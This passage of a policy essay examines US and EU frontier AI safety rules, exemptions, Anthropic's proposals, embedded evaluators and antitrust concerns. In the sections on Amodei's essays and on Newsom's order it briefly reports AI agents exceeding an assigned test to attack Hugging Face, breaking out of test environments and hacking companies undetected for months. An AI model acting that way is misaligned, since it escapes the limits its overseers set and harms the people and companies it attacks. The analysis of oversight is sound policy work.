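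The comparison with the GDPR fits other AI laws better. The EU's rules for high-risk systems apply directly to small companies, much as the GDPR does, and the app study gives some reason to expect fewer new products there. California's frontier law took effect only in January 2026, too recently for a comparable study.

### Whom the exemptions protect

Supporters of frontier safety laws answer the fixed-cost argument mainly with exemptions. Most of these laws have a compute threshold, and many add a test of the developer's size. The *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for the US federal government that Anthropic (2026) published in June, uses both. It would cover a developer only if it trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and is also large, with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion.

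Three hypothetical developers illustrate how the tests work. The first is a giant with $50 billion in revenue that uses 10^27 operations to train a model. The second is a start-up with $50 million in revenue that spends $80 million a year on research and uses 3 × 10^24 operations. The third is an open-weight laboratory with $20 million in revenue and billions from investors. It spends $1.5 billion a year on research and uses 2 × 10^26 operations.

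| Rule | Trigger for the heaviest duties | Giant | Start-up | Open-weight laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue | All duties | None | Basic reports only |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | All duties | None | Basic duties at most |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Closely follows California | All duties, including an outside audit | None | Basic duties at most |
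| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, with no revenue test | All duties | Ordinary duties for general-purpose models | All duties for "systemic risk" |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | More than 10^25 operations, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | All duties | None | All duties |

The three state laws don't apply to the start-up, so its 10% in the earlier illustration becomes zero. The fixed-cost argument fails as a general claim about frontier safety laws, because the smallest firms don't bear the cost. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft that closely follows the same state model. Illinois, unlike the other two states, requires outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies, but Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes even that bill as not particularly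 burdensome, since it applies only to the very largest developers.

SB 53 exempts smaller companies less completely than Amodei has claimed. In August 2026 he wrote that SB 53 and an earlier California bill, SB 1047, "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost. But under SB 53, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, has to publish a basic report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a full safety framework. The lighter duties are cheap for any company that can afford a training run of that size.

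The EU's rule is the exception because its threshold of 10^25 operations has no revenue test. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, which the French start-up Mistral released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Mistral's revenue was then far below $500 million, so none of the size tests in the table would have covered it. The EU allows smaller companies simpler ways to comply, and a developer may contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. Even so, critics of the law can point to a real case of a rule that applies to both a giant and a much smaller competitor.

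A size test also shifts the heaviest relative burden to companies that have just passed $500 million in revenue. A $5 million cost is 1% of such a company's revenue, a hundred times the giant's share, and the company is probably a more serious competitor to the giant than the start-up is. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on a $5 million cost for $2 million of extra sales. Few companies would stop growing for that reason, but duties that rise in steps would make the increase more gradual.

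The FRONTIER Act would place more duties on larger developers. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, any developer above 10^26 computing operations would owe transparency and incident reports. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a published safety framework, registration and a yearly independent audit. Developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending, of which there are about five, would also have to hire a licensed outside body for continuing assessment.

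Penalties can favour large companies too. The earlier federal draft set fines of up to $1 million a day. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* calculates that a company earning $30 billion a year could ignore one duty for a year and pay $365 million, about 1.2% of its revenue. It suggests instead a daily fine of $1 million or 0.1% of annual revenue, whichever is greater, which would be $30 million a day for that company. Anthropic's framework also recommends penalties that scale with worldwide revenue.

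### Whether the exemptions will last

Start-ups dispute that these exemptions spare them. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reports their objection and concludes that lawmakers should look less at the wording of any one bill and more at what AI companies experience. He doesn't give figures, but there are at least three ways an exemption might fail.

The most familiar objection is that a compute threshold goes out of date. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, a $140 million training run would cost about $24 million after five years, and a threshold meant for the largest developers would start to cover ordinary start-ups. Critics raised this objection to SB 1047, and its sponsors added a requirement that a covered model cost at least $100 million to train. LawAI, a legal think tank, warns that a threshold can also become too narrow. Distillation,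 in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one, can produce a capable model with far less compute. Some models also do more of their computation when answering a question than in training. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) adds that more efficient designs may make compute thresholds obsolete.

It matters who can update the threshold. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry and others. That would keep the threshold current, but it would also give large developers a yearly chance to argue for a lower one. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that covers any system above 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. Under that bill, an official could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to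 approve it by joint resolution. Companies would find it hard to influence that threshold, but Congress might well leave it in place for years after it had stopped making sense.

A start-up can also grow until the rule covers it. By then it will have $500 million in revenue or, under the framework, a billion-dollar research budget, so it can afford to comply. California adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, so a small laboratory may take on the full duties as soon as a large company buys it. That seems fair, since the new owner can afford them.

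The risk to companies that adapt someone else's model is harder to assess. California adds the compute used for later modifications to the compute used for the original training run. On one reading, a small company that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model could become a frontier developer, though it would have only the lighter duties. In Europe, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most start-ups that customise a model use far less than that.

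Safety rules can also burden start-ups through the supply chain. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could recover a $5 million compliance bill by raising prices 0.01%, which no customer would notice. Contracts are a bigger concern. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), advises companies that build on AI tools to discuss safety testing and incident reporting with their suppliers, because such practices will probably shape future contracts. A large developer that must report incidents may require its customers to report incidents to it, and a ten-person start-up would have little power to refuse.

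This is a reason to put the duties on the developer of the underlying AI model and to be careful about which of them it may pass on. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* supports this with a theoretical model of a general-purpose developer and a specialist who adapts its product. In that model, weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist can lead the two to invest less in safety than they would with no rules, while well-placed rules on both can benefit both. The theoretical model is simplified, and there were few real cases to test it against.

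### The claim about Anthropic's draft bill

One accusation, if true, would undo much of the case for exemptions as far as Anthropic is concerned. In October 2026 Politico reported that the company had been showing members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. Some weeks later Hot Air, a conservative site hostile to Anthropic, published a claim that the draft sets the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 training operations. California and New York set theirs at 10^26, and the leading models now take about 10^27, a hundred times the draft's reported figure. If the 10^25 threshold were the bill's only test, a start-up could fall under it with a $14 million training run.

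The draft is real, and 10^25 is also the compute figure in Anthropic's framework, but the framework pairs it with the size test. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the bill represents the framework's proposals. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called it "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post in AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reproduces all or much of his statement. Baker Botts also explains the bill using the framework's revenue and spending tests.

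Hot Air's passage defines a frontier model but leaves out which developers the bill would cover. A bill can set a low compute threshold for models and still apply only to companies above a certain size, as the framework does. The passage therefore doesn't establish that the bill would cover every developer whose model crosses the 10^25 threshold.

The company's own description of its bill doesn't settle the matter either. thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, considers the draft weaker than the framework, though the post also quotes Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as saying that the two match closely. Most of the readers quoted there complain that the bill would do too little to control large developers and would override too many state laws. That would be an odd reaction to a bill that covered start-ups at a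 hundredth of the frontier. The charge of a bare trigger is unproven and, on this evidence, probably wrong, but the draft's definition of a covered developer would decide it.

Critics can still reasonably object to the compute threshold. With a size test attached, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 adds only companies that are already large or heavily funded. But if Congress dropped the size test during negotiations and kept the 10^25 threshold, the bill would do what Hot Air fears. A higher threshold would guard against that and exempt few, if any, of the companies the framework is meant to cover.

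### Covering companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that the law should cover large AI developers as companies and give less weight to the properties of particular models, which are the usual trigger for regulation. A company might be covered once its yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a certain amount. American law often works this way in banking and insurance, where risky products change faster than anyone can define them.

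Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case is that risk depends on more than any one model. A modern AI system may combine several models with other software, and its abilities also depend on how much computing power it has when it runs, so the training compute of a single model is a poor guide to what the system can do. Risk also depends on how a company behaves. It might guard its technical secrets badly, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a law to cover between five and ten firms in the United States.

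This spending threshold addresses the fixed-cost argument more directly than a compute threshold does, because a company that spends $80 million a year stays below a billion-dollar line however cheap computing becomes. The line would still need to be adjusted for inflation. A spending threshold also covers well-funded laboratories that have no revenue. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* criticises the earlier federal draft because its revenue test would have missed Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that has raised more than $3 billion.

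A spending test has the weakness that if distillation lets a small company build a model that helps people make biological weapons, the test will exempt it. People who worry most about catastrophe care about what a model can do, however little its developer spends. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to rely less on model-based rules, not abolish them. Anthropic's framework combines the two approaches and suggests adding a capability threshold later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. That would be sensible on safety grounds, but it would also narrow the exemption that protects small developers. Lawmakers would then have to choose between covering every dangerous model and exempting every small company.

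### Liability instead of audits

Critics of safety paperwork often prefer liability, under which a developer pays for the damage it causes. Liability is attractive because the amount owed grows with the harm. Suppose a chatbot causes an average of two cents of damage per user each year. A developer with 500 million users would owe $10 million a year, and one with 50,000 users would owe $1,000. If the rules instead required a $5 million audit, both developers would pay the same amount.

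Lawsuits also have fixed costs. A small company that wins its case may still spend a few million dollars on lawyers, while a large company already has lawyers on staff. The threat of a suit could deter a cautious founder as much as an audit would.

In a catastrophe, what a company pays may no longer be proportional to the harm it causes, because the damage can exceed what it owns. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to be careful. A start-up with $20 million in assets that helps to cause $1 billion in damage loses at most $20 million, while a large developer could lose the full $1 billion. Liability would then favour the small company, but only because the victims would go largely unpaid. If the damage ran to trillions, the large developer couldn't pay for it all either.

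The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages when a smaller harm came close to being much worse, so that developers paid in advance for risks no court could compensate later. He would also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer would presumably want to inspect a developer before covering it, so the developer would be paying for something much like an audit.

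Lawmakers can combine safety requirements with liability. SB 1047 would have required safety plans and made developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. Anthropic's framework recommends that compliance with a federal law should not by itself protect a developer from claims under state law. This matters for competition as well as for victims. If passing an audit protected a developer, a very large one could buy that protection for 0.01% of its revenue, while a start-up exempt from audits would face the full claim.

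## Who would test the models and agree a slowdown

A size threshold determines which companies a safety rule covers, but someone still has to judge their models. The fiercest accusations of regulatory capture in 2026 were about who should do the judging. Amodei proposed outside testing with government power to block a model, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and a coordinated slowdown in development. Another proposal was an industry-backed oversight body, likened to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

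### Amodei's two essays

Amodei told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI needed a "testing and auditing regime", according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that his view had hardened because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because in July a group of OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He warned that within six to twelve months misaligned agents could build lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars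 in damage.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access close to an employee's, so they could check whether it follows the safety practices it claims. Companies in democratic countries would agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made that difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with China, while still restricting its supply of advanced chips. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought that if companies spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the risk.

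On 30 November he moved from voluntary steps to law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five principles for legislation, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) gives the main details:

1. Companies would assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block one it judged unsafe.
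3. Embedded evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the companies.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. A new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help to develop a more advanced one.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Amodei compares the wait before a new model can work on its successor to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Suppose that building a model takes 120 days and that each new model halves the time needed for the next. The gaps are then 120, 60, 30 and 15 days and so on, and they add up to less than 240 days however many generations follow. A 60-day wait would limit models building models to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own frontier-advancing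 models, with an exemption for safety work. A wait of that length would allow 26 generations a year. Older models and human researchers can carry on in the meantime, so the wait limits the feedback loop without stopping research.

A "qualified agency" could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This is the part of the plan most open to capture, because an agency that extends one company's wait but not its rival's gives the rival an advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, sees the regulator as the plan's weak point. He complained that the essay discusses at length how to make AI serve human interests, but not how to ensure that officials with the power to stop it also serve them.

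Amodei asks for too little, according to critics who fear AI more than he does. Representative Greg Casar responded to Part 2 by promoting his bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Either kind of law would face a hostile president. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the new Congress. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so a bill that every Democrat supported would still need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

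### The queue

In August, Sacks had dismissed an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He argued that such an agency would cause queues and handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same constraints. Kahn replies, correctly, that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones, but a labelling rule doesn't delay a model's release for months.

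How long a queue lasts depends partly on what happens when the regulator does nothing. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. They may then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court. An AI testing law could copy this, so that a company could release its model if an understaffed agency didn't act in time. The drawback is that a dangerous model might be released because the agency was too busy to stop it.

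Amodei responds to the capture charge by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller competitors. Testing could have this effect if it covered only models that advance the frontier. If a leader is four months ahead of a challenger and testing takes three months, the leader's model reaches customers only one month before the challenger's equivalent, which skips the test because it no longer advances the frontier. But if the challenger finds a better method and is about to overtake the leader, it faces the same three-month delay. Such a rule helps companies catch up but makes it harder for any company, old or new, to pull ahead.

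Sacks also objects that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", and faster testing wouldn't address that objection. An agency that can block a model has power over every developer's income. Congress could limit that power by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and allowing quick appeals to a court, but removing it entirely would leave the regulator unable to stop a dangerous release.

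### The cartel objection

After the September essay, Sacks wrote, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel," as quoted in Townhall. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues more fully that a joint slowdown would let the leading companies spend less on training without fear that a more aggressive rival would pass them. Evaluators embedded in every company could also help enforce the deal by exposing any company that secretly moved faster. Railroad cartels once lobbied for published rates, which similarly exposed any line that secretly undercut the others.

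The legal problem Amodei raised is real. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe structures. Even a sincere agreement among AI companies to slow down could therefore be illegal. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". He would need one whether he meant exactly what he wrote or wanted a cartel, so the request is poor evidence of either.

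There is good reason to be wary of such a waiver. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the major American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers had presented the arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, and they settled the case that year. AI companies allowed to discuss safety could similarly start discussing how little each of them needs to do about it.

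Congress has written antitrust waivers with safeguards before. The Defense Production Act gives companies some protection from antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements under it. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials monitor the agreement afterward. A similar waiver for AI could let companies agree on test methods and the pace of automated research, while barring them from discussing prices or customers.

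The antitrust objection also depends on whether the companies agree to slow down or Congress requires them to. A waiting period written into law requires no agreement between competitors, so it needs no antitrust waiver. Large developers might still have shaped the law to suit themselves, but that is a claim of regulatory capture and needs the same evidence as any other such claim. The antitrust objection is therefore strong against the second step of the September plan but weak against the speed limit in Part 2.

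Another design is harder to compare to a cartel. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds in advance for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives to shift resources from its riskiest research to safety, or to spreading existing AI faster. Cartels normally restrict what they sell to raise the price, whereas this plan would encourage companies to sell more of what they already have. Fist and his colleagues aren't certain that pacing AI development is worth its downsides, and they want any plan to avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies.

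### Whether the evaluators are independent

Amodei suggested METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI agents, as the kind of organisation that should have desks and badges inside AI companies. Sacks replied that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Only some of the ties that he and others allege are publicly documented.

The American Conservative's essay claims that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, partly funds METR. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. Anthropic confirmed to Fortune (2025) that Karnofsky was working on its responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises to adopt as its models become more capable.

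The claim that Karnofsky's family funds METR is weaker. METR publishes a list of its donors, and Open Philanthropy doesn't appear there under that name or its current one, Coefficient Giving. The list ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule out a grant. An older connection is that Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began before becoming independent in December 2023. Ajeya Cotra, who spent years at Open Philanthropy, also works at METR. These facts show only that METR and Karnofsky belong to the same small professional world.

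The link to Anthropic's investors is better documented. METR acknowledges funding recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which largely directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. METR also lists Schmidt Sciences, the charity of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, as a donor. Eric Schmidt invested in the same round. So at least two of the more than a dozen donors METR lists have ties to early Anthropic investors, though the list gives no amounts. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who financed Open Philanthropy, also took part in the round, but the Townhall column wrongly says he led it. The column's author, Erick Erickson, says Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of it.

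METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it gets "significant free tokens" to use their models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledged in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, it was willing to accept donations from employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if such donations made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier AI company. It can probably afford to, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

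Critics have a stronger case against Accenture, the consulting company that Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator on 18 September. The American Conservative's essay wrongly says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building the capacity for such work. But Anthropic is paying directly for Accenture's evaluations for now, and says the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported.

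Anthropic and Accenture also do other business together. In December 2025 they announced a joint group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. On the day of the evaluation announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. Accenture does not meet one of the letter's minimum conditions, that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier companies. The arrangement is at least not exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Anthropic can bring in evaluators with fewer conflicts.

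### What evaluators may see and publish

METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than its donor list. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's stock market debut, that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown at the time. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published either finding.

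Anthropic also had sole control over what was redacted from the November report, and its redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. "We redacted a lot," wrote Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons may be good, but outsiders have to take his word for it.

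That review was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, which is done on better terms. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal tools at Anthropic, and may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. If Anthropic removes something, METR can say publicly what kind of information it was and whether the removal was justified. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, and groups in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish their results.

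Conrad Stosz once led the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests models companies submit voluntarily. Before the October terms existed, he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that the companies were promising to set their own auditing terms and choose who would grade them, rather than asking for more oversight from the agency equipped to provide it. He found the phrase "embedded evaluators" ambiguous, and asked whether the evaluators could investigate thoroughly and remain independent. Stosz now works at Transluce, an evaluation lab that has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he has an interest in who gets this work. The October terms partly address his doubts when it comes to publication, but not his objection to companies choosing their evaluators, because Anthropic still chooses its own.

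thezvi doubts that the access matches the promise. The post argues that companies have intellectual property to protect and have therefore held back from full employee-like access. It also asks what an audit achieves if nothing follows from a bad result.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. A bank also can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential, so METR has more freedom than they do in that respect.

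Examiners who work inside a bank can still lose their independence. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim why its supervisors had missed so much. He reported in 2009 that they had been too deferential to the banks. This is the cultural capture that Kwak describes, and evaluators who work in the same office as AI researchers and share their outlook may be especially prone to it.

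### Three ways to appoint a tester

The proposals come down to three arrangements.

| | Government tester | Licensed private testers | Company-chosen testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through fees set by law | Developers, directly or through a shared fund | The developer, or the tester's own donors |
| Who appoints | The government | The government grants licences, then either assigns a tester or lets the developer pick | The developer |
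| Who may publish | The agency, within secrecy rules | The tester or the government, as the licence provides | The tester, as far as its contract allows |
| Who can block a model | The agency, if Congress gives it the power | The government, or the tester if the law requires its approval | Only the developer |

A government tester with the power to block models would be vulnerable to entry-barrier capture, because large developers would have good reason to press for slow or costly tests that a challenger couldn't afford. Corrosive capture is at least as likely in the near future. President Trump has called talk of AI's dangers to humanity a "hoax", and an agency under a president with that view could be left understaffed and approve every model it receives.

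Letting companies choose their own testers creates little barrier to entry, because no law makes a newcomer hire one. The danger is corrosive capture, because companies can cite their evaluators, or the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September, as a reason for Congress to leave them alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a safety group, sees the companies' talk of caution as a way to "dissipate and redirect" public pressure for action. Amodei himself wrote in Part 2 that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

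Licensed private testers fall between the two. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Governments would set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them, and every AI company would have to hire one. The FRONTIER Act takes a narrower approach, requiring the very largest developers to hire a licensed outside body. If developers can choose among the licensed testers, a lenient one will attract more business, which makes corrosive capture more likely.

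Brokerage firms fund their own licensing body, FINRA, through fees. It is a private organisation, and most firms that deal with the public must belong to it. Industry representatives sit on its board alongside public members, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve its rules. If frontier developers ran a similar body for AI, they could set membership conditions that start-ups can't meet and go easy on one another, so both kinds of capture would be possible. The Commission is the main check on this in finance, and AI has no equivalent.

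The government could instead assign the testers, and good experimental evidence supports this. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

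Testing an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, and there are few qualified testers to assign. The experiment also changed how testers were paid, appointed and checked all at once, so it can't show whether pooled funding alone, which Anthropic favours in the long run, would do much good if AI companies still chose their own evaluators.

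## Whether warnings of catastrophe change policy and displace other concerns

When Sacks held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a regulatory frenzy in the states, he implied that its warnings had considerable influence. It is hard to show that a warning caused the law that followed it, because officials might have acted anyway after an accident, before an election, or because millions of voters had started using a new product. The spring of 2023 and September 2026 are good test cases because both times prominent people warned of extinction and some governments acted within months.

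### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Two weeks later Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

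On 30 October President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Two days later the British government opened an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Big bang, low bar* records that existential risk had by then come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament.

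The summit is the clearer case of influence. The British government proposed light regulation through existing agencies in a white paper on 29 March. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May and announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control. No accident in those ten weeks explains the change of emphasis. ChatGPT's popularity explains why ministers were thinking about AI, and Sunak wanted an international role for Britain, but neither gave him much reason to choose catastrophe over, say, jobs as the theme. The summit produced a declaration by 28 countries and the EU, and Britain set up an institute to test models, but no developer took on a legal duty.

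Biden's order is harder to attribute to the warnings. The White House had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the order's sections on discrimination, privacy and workers largely continued that work. The warnings best explain the reporting rule for very large models, which had no counterpart in the Blueprint. But the order contained neither the pause proposed in the open letter nor the licences Altman had suggested. Biden also had other sources of alarm. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, had given the President more to worry about.

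Congress heard the same warnings but passed no major safeguards. Senator John Hickenlooper complained late in 2026 that too little had happened since Democrats formed a working group three years earlier, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days of Coxon's post. *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, in The Straits Times, reported that they included lawmakers who seldom work on AI policy, and that the reaction was broader than to earlier warnings from company staff. The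 warnings clearly affected what politicians talked about that week.

Much of the legislation was already under way, though. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the FRONTIER Act and a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" both date from 23 July, and Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced their superintelligence ban on 3 September. A bill on rogue AI agents came the day after Coxon's post, but its sponsors cited the July attack on Hugging Face. California's legislature had passed its bills on AI auditing by 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

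In California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom cited AI agents that had hacked companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. He wrote that these revelations had prompted many Americans and some company leaders to call for slower development and stricter rules. If he is right, the warnings were partly a result of the incidents. But politicians choose which reasons to put in an order, so this is evidence about Newsom's thinking but doesn't prove what caused the warnings.

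In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a kill switch. In his 2026 order he asked officials how to introduce both, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out. Well-known researchers had also been warning of catastrophe in 2024, but that had not persuaded him to sign the bill. By 2026 AI agents had broken out of their test environments, the public was alarmed, and Newsom was a likely candidate for president. Boston 25 News' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* describes several of his potential rivals making similar moves at the same time.

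Public opinion had moved with the incidents. In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Warnings on their own may affect the public less than people on both sides assume. Less than a year earlier, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction had failed to mobilise people for long. Their test of messages on 1,063 respondents supported talking about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Some of the researchers work for an advocacy group that wants the public to engage with AI risk, so they had no obvious reason to play down the effect of warnings.

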